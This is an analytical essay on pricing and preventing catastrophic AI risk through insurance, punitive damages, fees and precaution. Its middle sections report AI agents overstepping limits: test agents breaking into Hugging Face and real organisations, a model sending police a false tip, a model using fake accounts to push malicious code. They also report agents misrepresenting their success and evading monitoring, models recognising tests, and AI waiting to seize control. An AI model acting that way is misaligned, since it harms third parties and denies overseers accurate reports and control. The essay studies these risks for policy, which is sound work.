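Carpenter and colleagues propose having insurers estimate how much harm AI disasters would do, in an exercise modelled on the yearly one in the government's terrorism insurance programme. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the terrorism exercise since 2017, and at least 90% respond. A third party combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see any one company's figures. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, whereas a voluntary exercise by the Lloyd's insurance market had 57 participants in 2023.

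The exercise can reveal specific gaps in cover before an attack happens. Recamara (2026) reports in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that, in the Treasury's model, an attack on data centres in Virginia would cause $14.6 billion of insured losses. About 88% of those losses would be in a type of cover that the terrorism programme was not designed to handle.

But the Treasury asks insurers how much a disaster would cost, not how likely it is. If the Virginia attack had a 1% chance of happening in a year, the expected insured loss would be $146 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be $1.46 million. The exercise provides only one of the two numbers needed to set a charge, and the government doesn't use the results to charge anyone. It could still help Trout's agency, which would need estimates of the damage.

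Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters may be much larger and less predictable than terrorist attacks. But they argue that terrorism insurance seemed hopeless in autumn 2001 and is now a thriving business, and that many AI disasters would involve familiar kinds of damage. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. That seems unlikely while insurers estimate only the cost of a disaster, because a very expensive disaster can also be very improbable.

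### Catastrophes without smaller accidents

Punitive damages can deter a catastrophe only if developers expect a smaller accident with some of the same causes to come first. Weil concedes that his plan would work badly otherwise. He thinks no accident has to happen, as long as developers believe that one is likely and act accordingly. On the AXRP podcast, he suggested that a model might try to take control too early and fail, perhaps after scamming people online to gather resources. Or it might have only a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial, for which getting caught wouldn't matter. Even if one model didn't cause a smaller accident first, a slightly different version might, so a developer couldn't be sure of avoiding punitive damages.

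Developers might also prevent the lesser accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, as Weil accepts in the comments on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The formula partly solves this problem because it divides by the probability of the lesser accident. If a developer halved that probability from 1% to 0.5% but left the one in a million chance of catastrophe unchanged, a fixed award of $1 billion would cost it $5 million on average, down from $10 million. Under the formula, the award would rise to $2 billion and the average cost would stay at $10 million. But if the developer reduced the chance of the lesser accident to one in 100,000, the award would be $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay.

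Weil proposes concentrating damages on the accidents most closely tied to the catastrophic risk. The award should be large if the best way to prevent that kind of accident would also greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, and small if it would hardly affect that chance. A model that deceived its monitors would cost its developer far more than one that libelled somebody. This encourages developers to take the right precautions, but it can't charge them for a danger that never produces a small accident, such as a model that behaves well until it can take control. A fee based on a survey of experts could include that danger if the experts thought of it.

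Large awards could also lead developers to hide accidents. Farquhar and colleagues worried that charging labs more after a near miss would discourage them from reporting it. They proposed leaving recent accidents out of the risk assessment or barring insurers from raising premiums over them. Weil can't make a similar exception, since the near miss is the reason for the award. A developer facing $1 billion in punitive damages for $10 million of harm might offer a generous private settlement before the victims understood what had gone wrong. Regulators would then not get the kind of report that nuclear inspectors use to prevent the next accident.

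### Estimating the chance

The $1 billion and $100 billion awards differ only because of the estimated chance of catastrophe, and experts on AI disagree about that chance by more than a factor of 100. Weil reasonably replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator who requires a month of testing, for example, must think the danger justifies the delay. A jury would at least have seen how the system failed, but it would still have to judge the risk as it should have looked when the developer deployed the system, since by the time of the trial everyone knows that the catastrophe didn't happen.

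Weil also told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate, provided their errors aren't biased in one direction. This is true only when developers can pay even the awards that are too high. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion and the developer has only that much. If half of juries award nothing and the other half award $200 billion, the average award is correct, but the developer pays an average of only $50 billion.

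Fees have the same problem earlier in the process. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold 2025) calls a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Trout's survey would gather more opinions than a trial and reward experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. The government would also have to decide how to combine their answers. If half the experts said one in a million and half said one in 10,000, the ordinary average would give a fee of about $505 million for a $10 trillion catastrophe. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to high answers, would give $100 million. Investors in the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposed would have to make the same estimate, though with their own money at risk.

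### Courts and legislatures

American courts are unlikely to award the damages Weil wants. They normally require proof of malice or recklessness before they punish a defendant, and an AI developer could cause a disaster without either. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and the award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the compensation. Trout thinks such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process.

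Weil doesn't really expect courts to change their minds. He told AXRP that two much more eminent scholars, Polinsky and Shavell, had argued for setting punitive damages by what deterrence requires, and that courts hadn't followed them either. But a state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also give developers advance notice, which might satisfy the constitutional objection. He was still making the case for these damages in 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk by him. The Trump administration, however, prefers existing liability law, which stands in the way of his plan.

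Legislators could also require developers to carry more insurance coverage as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Weil, like Trout, thinks this would restrain executives who underrate the danger. If no insurer would cover a model and investors wouldn't put up enough money instead, the developer couldn't deploy it. The premium would make developers pay for the risk before any harm occurred. Weil and Arnold warn that insurance can't do this without liability, because an insurer that never expects to pay has no reason to charge more for a dangerous model.

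Trout's fee needs no change in the law of damages, but a legislature would have to create it, and a developer might avoid it by training its models in another country. Weil admits that liability has a similar weakness. A treaty requiring the United States and China to enforce each other's court judgments would help, but he doubts it is feasible.

### A price for extinction

The $10 trillion in these examples comes from valuing a million deaths at $10 million each. At the same rate, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would come to $80,000 trillion, more than 600 years of the world's current output. This looks absurd as a price, and nobody could collect or spend it.

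However, a charge doesn't require anyone to accept that price for certain extinction. Government agencies base their $10 million figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that figure, avoiding a one in a million chance of death is worth about $10 to each person. A training run with a one in a million chance of killing everyone therefore imposes a cost of $10 on each of 8 billion people, or $80 billion. This is a more reasonable way to calculate it, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and including them would raise the charge, perhaps enormously. Weil told AXRP that he wants developers to be as careful as they would be if they owned the world.

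Punitive damages can't impose a cost of that size. If the lesser accident had a 1% chance, the award would be $8 trillion, and Anthropic's $245 billion would cover about 3% of it. The government could at least demand a fee of $80 billion for each training run, but most developers would cancel the run or try to show that it was safer. If the risk estimate was right, that would be the correct result unless the model was worth more than $80 billion to society. If the true chance was one in 100 million, the fee should have been $800 million, which many developers could afford, and the government would have stopped the run by charging too much. An $80 billion fee is close to a ban, and nobody knows how to measure the probability that determines whether it is justified.

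## The case that most AI failures stay bounded

A fee of $80 billion makes sense only if a training run could plausibly end in catastrophe. But some researchers think nearly all AI failures will be bounded, meaning that people and institutions can survive the harm, repair it or compensate for it, and learn from it. If they are right, capital, insurance and liability could work for AI much as they do for banks and fuel tanks.

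### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025, but think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

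Their argument depends on how slowly people come to rely on an invention. Narayanan gives an example in slides of the same title. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who write simple apps with the editor are early adopters. People reorganise their work around it only later.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital will be slower to trust the next tool.

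They use similar reasoning against the fear that a powerful AI system will pursue the wrong goal. A system has to do well on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that takes instructions too literally would fail at that stage. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one job out of 1,000, and a company first tries it on 10,000 minor jobs. The company should see about ten mistakes, and the chance that it sees none is about 1 in 22,000.

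Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to step in. They think this would still be true if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it. If a model made itself much better at designing drugs, for example, those drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. They also rejected some readers' interpretation of the essay as saying that AI would be unimportant or easy to predict.

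### Trial and error

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely less on forecasts and more on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted resilience with anticipation, in which a society tries to predict and prevent dangers. He thought anticipation wasted money on dangers that never arrived and blocked new technologies that would have made people safer.

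Suppose a society faces 20 possible dangers. It can prevent each one for 5, but only one will happen and nobody knows which. Preventing all 20 costs 100. If the society waits, and the damage costs 40 to repair, it saves 60. Waiting looks even better if the danger that happens is not one of the 20, because the 100 would not have prevented it.

AI's effects on society do seem hard to list in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected did not happen. They also note that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI's technical progress remarkably well but got its social effects mostly wrong.

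The comparison reverses if the danger costs 1,000 to repair, and it no longer applies if nobody is left to do the repairs. The philosopher Robert Goodin had made this objection to trial and error in nuclear power, arguing that the method suits only activities whose errors are likely to be small. Wildavsky favoured many small trials over a few large ones, and he accepted acting in advance against dangers that people could predict well and knew how to prevent. His argument therefore applies to AI only if a mistake in one trial doesn't spread to everything else.

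### What went wrong in 2026

From 9 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had tasks they couldn't complete and searched for helpful material, first in OpenAI's own systems and then at Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites an independent investigation that found about 700 agents took part. The agents attempted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026).

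The agents reached five customer datasets, one database, internal credentials and some code repositories (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to users. The immediate work fell to its staff, who worked around the clock to contain the attack, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). *Hugging Face Faces Security Breach from Rogue AI Agent* (ThreatCluster, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to strengthen cybersecurity. Even if OpenAI had met that request in full, the sum would have been tiny compared with the losses that insurers worry about. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily,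 *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026).

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model reached 15 real systems in about an hour. In the most serious case, another model took several hundred rows of data from a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target (Fortune 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor Anthropic has since built that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a human.

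The actions Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude acting without permission on real websites, where it ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

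While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Human attackers with AI tools probably did more damage than any of these tests, but nobody has a reliable total. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks between September and November, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com), and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches. The losses fell on the breached companies and the people whose data they held. The British centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it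 had seen. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos likewise thinks familiar precautions still decided the outcome of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

This record fits the normal-technology view quite well. The victims survived, the known losses were small, and the developers changed their practices within weeks. The incidents also got politicians' attention. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts the attack on Hugging Face as one of two events that made AI safety dominate public debate in September. Minor failures are also common enough to study. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, so researchers have around 170 examples of each to learn from.

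But the attack on Hugging Face challenges the claim that AI does harm only on deployment. One of the models involved was an unreleased prototype, and the harm reached another company while OpenAI was still running tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a route to the internet is effectively deployment, and that Hugging Face's own defences were the kind of outside limit they have in mind. That is a fair reply, but it means that customers and regulators had no chance to step in first, because only OpenAI could have stopped the agents from getting out.

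### From "bounded so far" to "bounded"

Losses from wars, earthquakes and pandemics have a heavy tail, which means that extreme events are rare but a single one can cause greater losses than all the earlier events combined. Past losses are therefore a much poorer guide to future losses than the heights of 100 adults are to the tallest person one is likely to meet.

Suppose AI incidents come in seven sizes, from $1 million to $1 trillion, and each size is one-fifth as common as the next smaller size.

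| Loss per incident | Average number in 100 incidents | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80 | $80 million |
| $10 million | 16 | $160 million |
| $100 million | 3.2 | $320 million |
| $1 billion | 0.64 | $640 million |
| $10 billion | 0.13 | $1.3 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.026 | $2.6 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.005 | $5.1 billion |

There is an 85% chance that none of the first 100 incidents costs more than $1 billion. From such a record, an analyst would estimate the average loss at about $12 million, but the true average is about $102 million. Incidents of $10 billion or more, which the analyst has never seen, make up 88% of the expected loss.

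These figures are invented, and too few AI incidents have a known cost to show how heavy the real tail is. But a hundred small incidents would be likely whether or not the tail was heavy, so they are poor evidence against a heavy tail.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their essay describes the median outcome and does not try to quantify probabilities. A median is useful to a company planning its software budget, but it is the wrong number for deciding how large a financial buffer should be. If there is a 90% chance that AI never causes a loss above $1 billion and a 10% chance that it causes one of $10 trillion, the median loss is at most $1 billion, but the expected loss is at least $1 trillion.

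Selection makes the record even less informative, because only survivors can study one. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face a 20% chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 each face a 0.1% chance. After ten years, about 107 of the first group and 990 of the second are left, all with the same clean record. A survivor can reasonably guess that it belongs to the safer group, because 90% of survivors do. But if the more dangerous group's risk were only 1% a year, most of its members would survive too, and a clean record would barely help a survivor tell which group it was in.

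Incidents that people survive are subject to a milder kind of selection, because somebody has to notice them. OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face said so, according to Fortune. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and which it found in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. A search of that size is reassuring. Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the four cases, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that hid its actions well would be less likely to appear in the sample.

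### Harmless because weak

A good safety record can also depend on something temporary. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

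Developers are working hard to remove the limits on AI capability, so past failures may be a poor guide to future ones. Suppose they halve the rate at which models misbehave every year, but the damage from each failure grows tenfold a year because the models become more capable. Expected harm then grows fivefold a year, even though the models are behaving better.

Anthropic argues in part that its experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in its current ones. But it lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to the new ones, at the point when Anthropic most needed it.

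An AI failure may also cause no harm because nobody tried to exploit it. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters were off for conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If none of those 133 million conversations helped to make a weapon, the most likely reason is that very few contractors wanted one. The same gap in a product open to everyone could have led to harm.

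People can therefore accept the record of 2026 and still expect much worse. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

### Whether warnings would come in time

Nearly everyone expects more small failures. The main dispute is whether they would teach people enough to prevent a catastrophe.

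OpenAI argued for gradualism in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated weak models with great caution, for example by holding back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a series of steps, in which the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing each model while the harm from its mistakes is still tolerable, watching what goes wrong and fixing it before the next release.

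Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can safely test their methods only on AI systems that are too weak to take over.
2. The methods have to work on a system that is strong enough.
3. The stronger system will differ in ways that matter, partly because it will have options that no earlier system had.
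4. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be able to correct them.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can bring the probe back to repair it. In their view, small failures will happen and engineers will learn from them, but there will be only one attempt at the decisive problem.

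The two sides disagree about how much the company could learn from trying its model on 10,000 minor jobs. The trial works if the model errs as often in minor jobs as in important ones. But if the model behaves well until it has the chance to take control, the company would see no mistakes in 10,000 jobs, or even in 10 million.

Gradualists can answer that there is probably no sharp line between systems that can take over and systems that can't. Many models of different strengths will be running at once, so one of them may well make the kind of premature attempt Weil described. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that could win would also be able to wait. Both sides could be right about different systems, in which case it matters how long models remain strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed.

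That time depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a model has to become eight times as capable to get from its first serious attempt to one that succeeds. The length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling every four months. If capability doubles at the same rate, people have a year to act on the warning. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times faster, people would have about five weeks. OpenAI announced that it was slowing down 40 days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

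In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes how this kind of acceleration leads many people to expect superintelligence within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such fast scenarios, which accounts for much of their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Companies may find it hard to tell when the acceleration begins. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

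### Evidence that could settle it

The incidents of 2026 don't settle the argument, because both sides would have expected them. If a gradualist had put the chance of a year of small, survivable failures at 95%, and Yudkowsky and Soares had put it at 90%, someone who started at 50–50 between the two views should now favour the gradualist by only about 51 to 49.

A more telling test would be whether developers can predict from one generation of models how the next will fail. Before training a new model, a developer could write down which kinds of misbehaviour it expects and how often. If these forecasts stayed accurate as models became more capable, that would support iterative deployment, while a kind of failure that nobody had forecast would count against it. For example, the break-ins at Anthropic each involved a single copy of Claude, while hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging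 Face. A developer that had studied only the first kind of failure might have been unprepared for the second.

Researchers also need to know whether models behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the two for six models. All six did worse on safety tests than in similar real situations, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour a lot. The tests may therefore have made these models look more dangerous than they were. But a future model that worked out the purpose of a test could use that knowledge to look safer.

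Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had recognised the test. Researchers could help settle this by comparing the models in situations that the models can't tell from real work. If the newer models still behaved better, Anthropic could claim to have learned from Mythos 5's failure. Otherwise, the newer models would mostly have learned to recognise tests.

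To learn from a failure, people also have to work out what happened. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to help read the records, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident, according to MINT Research. Some of the most important findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. If investigations become harder as models improve, people could learn very little even from a long series of warnings.

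The most informative event would be a serious attempt by an AI system to gain lasting control that people detected and stopped. It would be strong evidence against treating AI as an ordinary tool, weaken the claim that the first real attempt must succeed, and give gradualists the warning they expect. If people never detected such an attempt, gradualists would take that as a sign that the models did not have the goal of taking control, while Yudkowsky and Soares would suspect that the models were waiting until they could win.

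## The case that prevention must replace buffers

A developer or government that can't tell whether a warning will come still has to decide how to protect people in the meantime. Some writers conclude that it should stop relying on buffers for the worst AI failures and try to make those failures impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI failures could do irreversible harm that nobody could pay for.
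2. A buffer absorbs a loss only after the harm has happened.
3. Only measures that act beforehand can therefore protect anyone from those failures.
4. The chance of such a failure is too large to ignore.
5. Prevention can reduce that chance at a price worth paying.

The claim about buffers is true of capital and insurance payouts, but a fee collected before a training run could encourage prevention. The claims about the chance of failure and the cost of prevention are much more disputed.

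### From bad loans to harmful actions

The most formal version of the argument comes from Nagaraj and Lee, who start from the formula for a bank's expected credit losses and rebuild it for AI agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The first two terms match the probability of default and the loss given default in the bank formula. Blast radius, the number of accounts, records or dollars an action can reach, replaces exposure.

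The longer an agent works between human checks, the more likely it is to take a harmful action. If each step has a chance h of going wrong, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In the monograph's main example, an agent serving customers takes 12 important steps per session, each with a 0.4% chance of causing a financial loss, so about 4.7% of sessions cause a loss. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. The operator normally notices and repairs 85% of the harm, leaving 15%.

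An attacker makes all three factors worse at once. In the example, an attack raises the chance of harm at each step to 18%, cuts the recoverable share to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. About 91% of attacked sessions then go wrong, and the formula gives an expected harm roughly 240 times higher than in a normal session. An analyst who multiplied the factors' separate averages would underestimate the expected loss, which was 2.1 times that product in the simulation. Attacks affected only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

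A bank sets aside capital for losses far above the average. Nagaraj and Lee think an agent's operator has no equivalent, for three reasons. First, a bank's losses are all in money, but an agent might leak private records and break the law in the same session, and there is no agreed way to add those harms together. Second, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, whereas extra reviewers can't make up for a missing backup. Third, nobody can take back a leaked dataset the way a bank can earn back lost money.

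The lack of a common unit is the weakest of these reasons, since courts routinely award money for injuries and privacy breaches. Irreversibility is the strongest, and the main theorem depends on it.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. At a 99% level, that means the average over the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose an irreversible action does harm of at least θ and occurs in a fraction p of sessions, where p is below 1%. If neither review nor repair can affect it, then

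expected shortfall ≥ θ × p / 0.01

In the example, about 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. More than half of the worst 1% of sessions therefore include one, and the average loss across that 1% is at least about $30,000. Even with unlimited reviewers and perfect backups, the average would be at least about twelve times the operator's limit of $2,500. The simulated average was higher, about $148,000, because many of the transfers were much larger than $50,000.

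The result depends on measuring the average of the worst cases. The Basel formula instead measures losses only up to the 99.9% level, so a disaster with a one in 2,000 chance each year would hardly raise the capital requirement, however much harm it did.

To meet the limit, the operator has to make most of the transfers impossible, for example by refusing the agent permission to send money outside the company. This is a preventive control because it makes a dangerous action impossible instead of detecting it or limiting its effects. The cheapest plan in the example prevents about 99% of the irreversible transfers, even though Nagaraj and Lee priced a unit of prevention at four times a unit of review. They call all these numbers illustrative, so the example shows how the argument works but doesn't measure the risk of any real agent.

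### Can review stop the action?

The theorem assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, so its conclusion that such controls won't stop the action is close to true by definition. Nagaraj and Lee concede that the assumption is a claim about how a particular system is built, "not a universal law". If reviewers could block a share q of the transfers, the expected shortfall would fall to 1 − q times its earlier level.

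| Share of irreversible transfers blocked by review | Expected shortfall from the rest |
|---|---|
| None | $148,000 |
| 90% | $14,800 |
| 99% | $1,480 |

In another part of the example, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and the operator would still exceed its limit about sixfold. If they blocked 99%, it could meet the limit without any prevention, provided its other losses were small. This weakens the claim that review can never be enough to a claim that it must be extremely good.

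The assumption holds when the harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. Once a model's weights are on the internet, or a terrorist has read instructions for making a virus, a reviewer can only record what happened. The assumption also holds in practice if agents act faster than people can check them, or if reviewers can't recognise a dangerous action.

Human review can prevent harm when the action has to wait for it. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day while someone checks it, and Anthropic's new monitor blocks attempts to leave a test environment before it alerts a human. Nagaraj and Lee would count some of these arrangements as prevention, because they recommend sending irreversible actions through a separate channel with its own authorisation. The theorem is therefore best read as an argument for controls that act before the harm, which can include a reviewer with the power to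 refuse.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to be able to name the action to be forbidden. An operator can withdraw permission to make transfers, but no single permission covers taking control of the world. An AI system might take control through steps that are each harmless and useful, such as renting computers and persuading people, and an agent that could do none of them would be of little use. The slow loss of human influence may involve no irreversible act. The theorem is most useful for dangers that people understand well enough to list as forbidden actions.

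### Many agents on one model

The same reasoning applies to a large number of agents that run on one model. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a shock that affects every copy, such as an attack that works on all of them. Each agent then has a 20% chance of doing $1 million of irreversible harm, and otherwise does none. The average loss per agent in the worst 1% of cases is

$1 million × 20% × 0.5% / 1% = $100,000

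As with firms that share a model, adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure, and neither does better detection after the action. Operators can lower it by making the action harder or by moving some agents to a different model. If they halved both the chance of the action and the share of agents exposed, the figure would fall to $25,000.

Moving agents to different models helps less if the agents can talk to one another, because an agent that an attacker has taken over might persuade the others to act. Nagaraj and Lee also conclude more generally that no amount of monitoring agents while they run lowers the chance of an irreversible event that is over before anyone can respond.

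### Deciding without reliable odds

An operator can choose its own limit on tail risk, but society as a whole has to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and it may not know the odds. Sunstein addressed this problem in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). Under the mildest form of his principle, regulators would count the full expected cost of a catastrophe even if it is very unlikely, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never seen. Under a stronger form, regulators would pay more than the expected cost to guard against it, as households do when they buy insurance.

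If nobody can estimate the odds, Sunstein thinks regulators may sometimes use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose releasing a model would gain 100 or lose 10,000, and holding it back would gain 20 or lose 10. Under maximin, they would hold it back. They would do so even if the possible gain from release were 5,000, although most people would then want to know the odds. Sunstein therefore prefers to keep maximin for cases where the cautious option requires giving up little.

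Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) take a stricter position in *The Precautionary Principle*. They would apply the principle only to risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. Because small chances of ruin add up, they reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for these risks and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take them. They would leave nuclear power to normal risk management because the damage from an accident stays fairly local.

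However, they would apply the principle to genetically modified crops. Farmers had grown these crops since the 1990s, and most scientists who had studied them considered them no more dangerous than other crops. The example exposes a weakness in the principle, because applying it requires deciding which activities could cause ruin, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too.

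### Infinite expected losses

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed how unlikely disasters can dominate an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He argued that people have seen too few extreme events to rule out much worse ones, so their estimates should have a fat tail. Economists also usually assume that a loss matters more to people who have less. For example, a fall in consumption to a tenth of its present level might count as 10 units of harm, a fall to a hundredth as 100, and so on.

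| Consumption falls to | Harm | Chance with a fat tail | Expected harm | Chance with a thin tail | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.025 |

With the thin tail, each further row adds half as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds 0.2. With the fat tail, each further row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit and society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the risk. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

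William Nordhaus (2011) objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm did grow without limit, people would pay unlimited sums to remove even a minute chance of ruin, yet they cross roads and take dangerous jobs for modest rewards. Nordhaus also pointed out that a society that sees a disaster developing can change course before the worst happens.

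Nordhaus's objection to infinite harm is convincing. If extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is also finite, and the risk is worth taking if its probability is small enough. Weitzman knew that his theorem needed such a limit on losses, and stressed that the answer would depend heavily on where analysts set it. But Nordhaus's point about changing course is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because people who had permanently lost control couldn't change course. Fat tails are therefore a good reason to study the worst cases closely, but they don't justify a ban by themselves.

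### When every option is dangerous

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action carries some risk of disaster. Taleb and colleagues answer that their version leaves daily life alone, since acts like crossing a road can't ruin humanity. This answer works less well for AI, because a country that stopped training models might let a more reckless one take the lead, or might lack the tools to stop a pandemic. If building AI and not building it both carry some chance of ruin, the principle gives no basis for choosing between them, and governments must again compare probabilities. Wildavsky's complaint that precaution blocks inventions that would make people safer also applies here.

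Slowing AI down also harms people, because it delays cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still argues in the essay for slowing it down.

A rough calculation shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose AI would bring cures that save a million lives a year, so a million people would die if it were delayed by a year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at 10% will think almost any useful delay can do this, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think no delay can.

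### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) models how many years society should use AI before stopping for good. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. At first, using AI for another year adds 10% to consumption, while the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, so the risk is worth taking.

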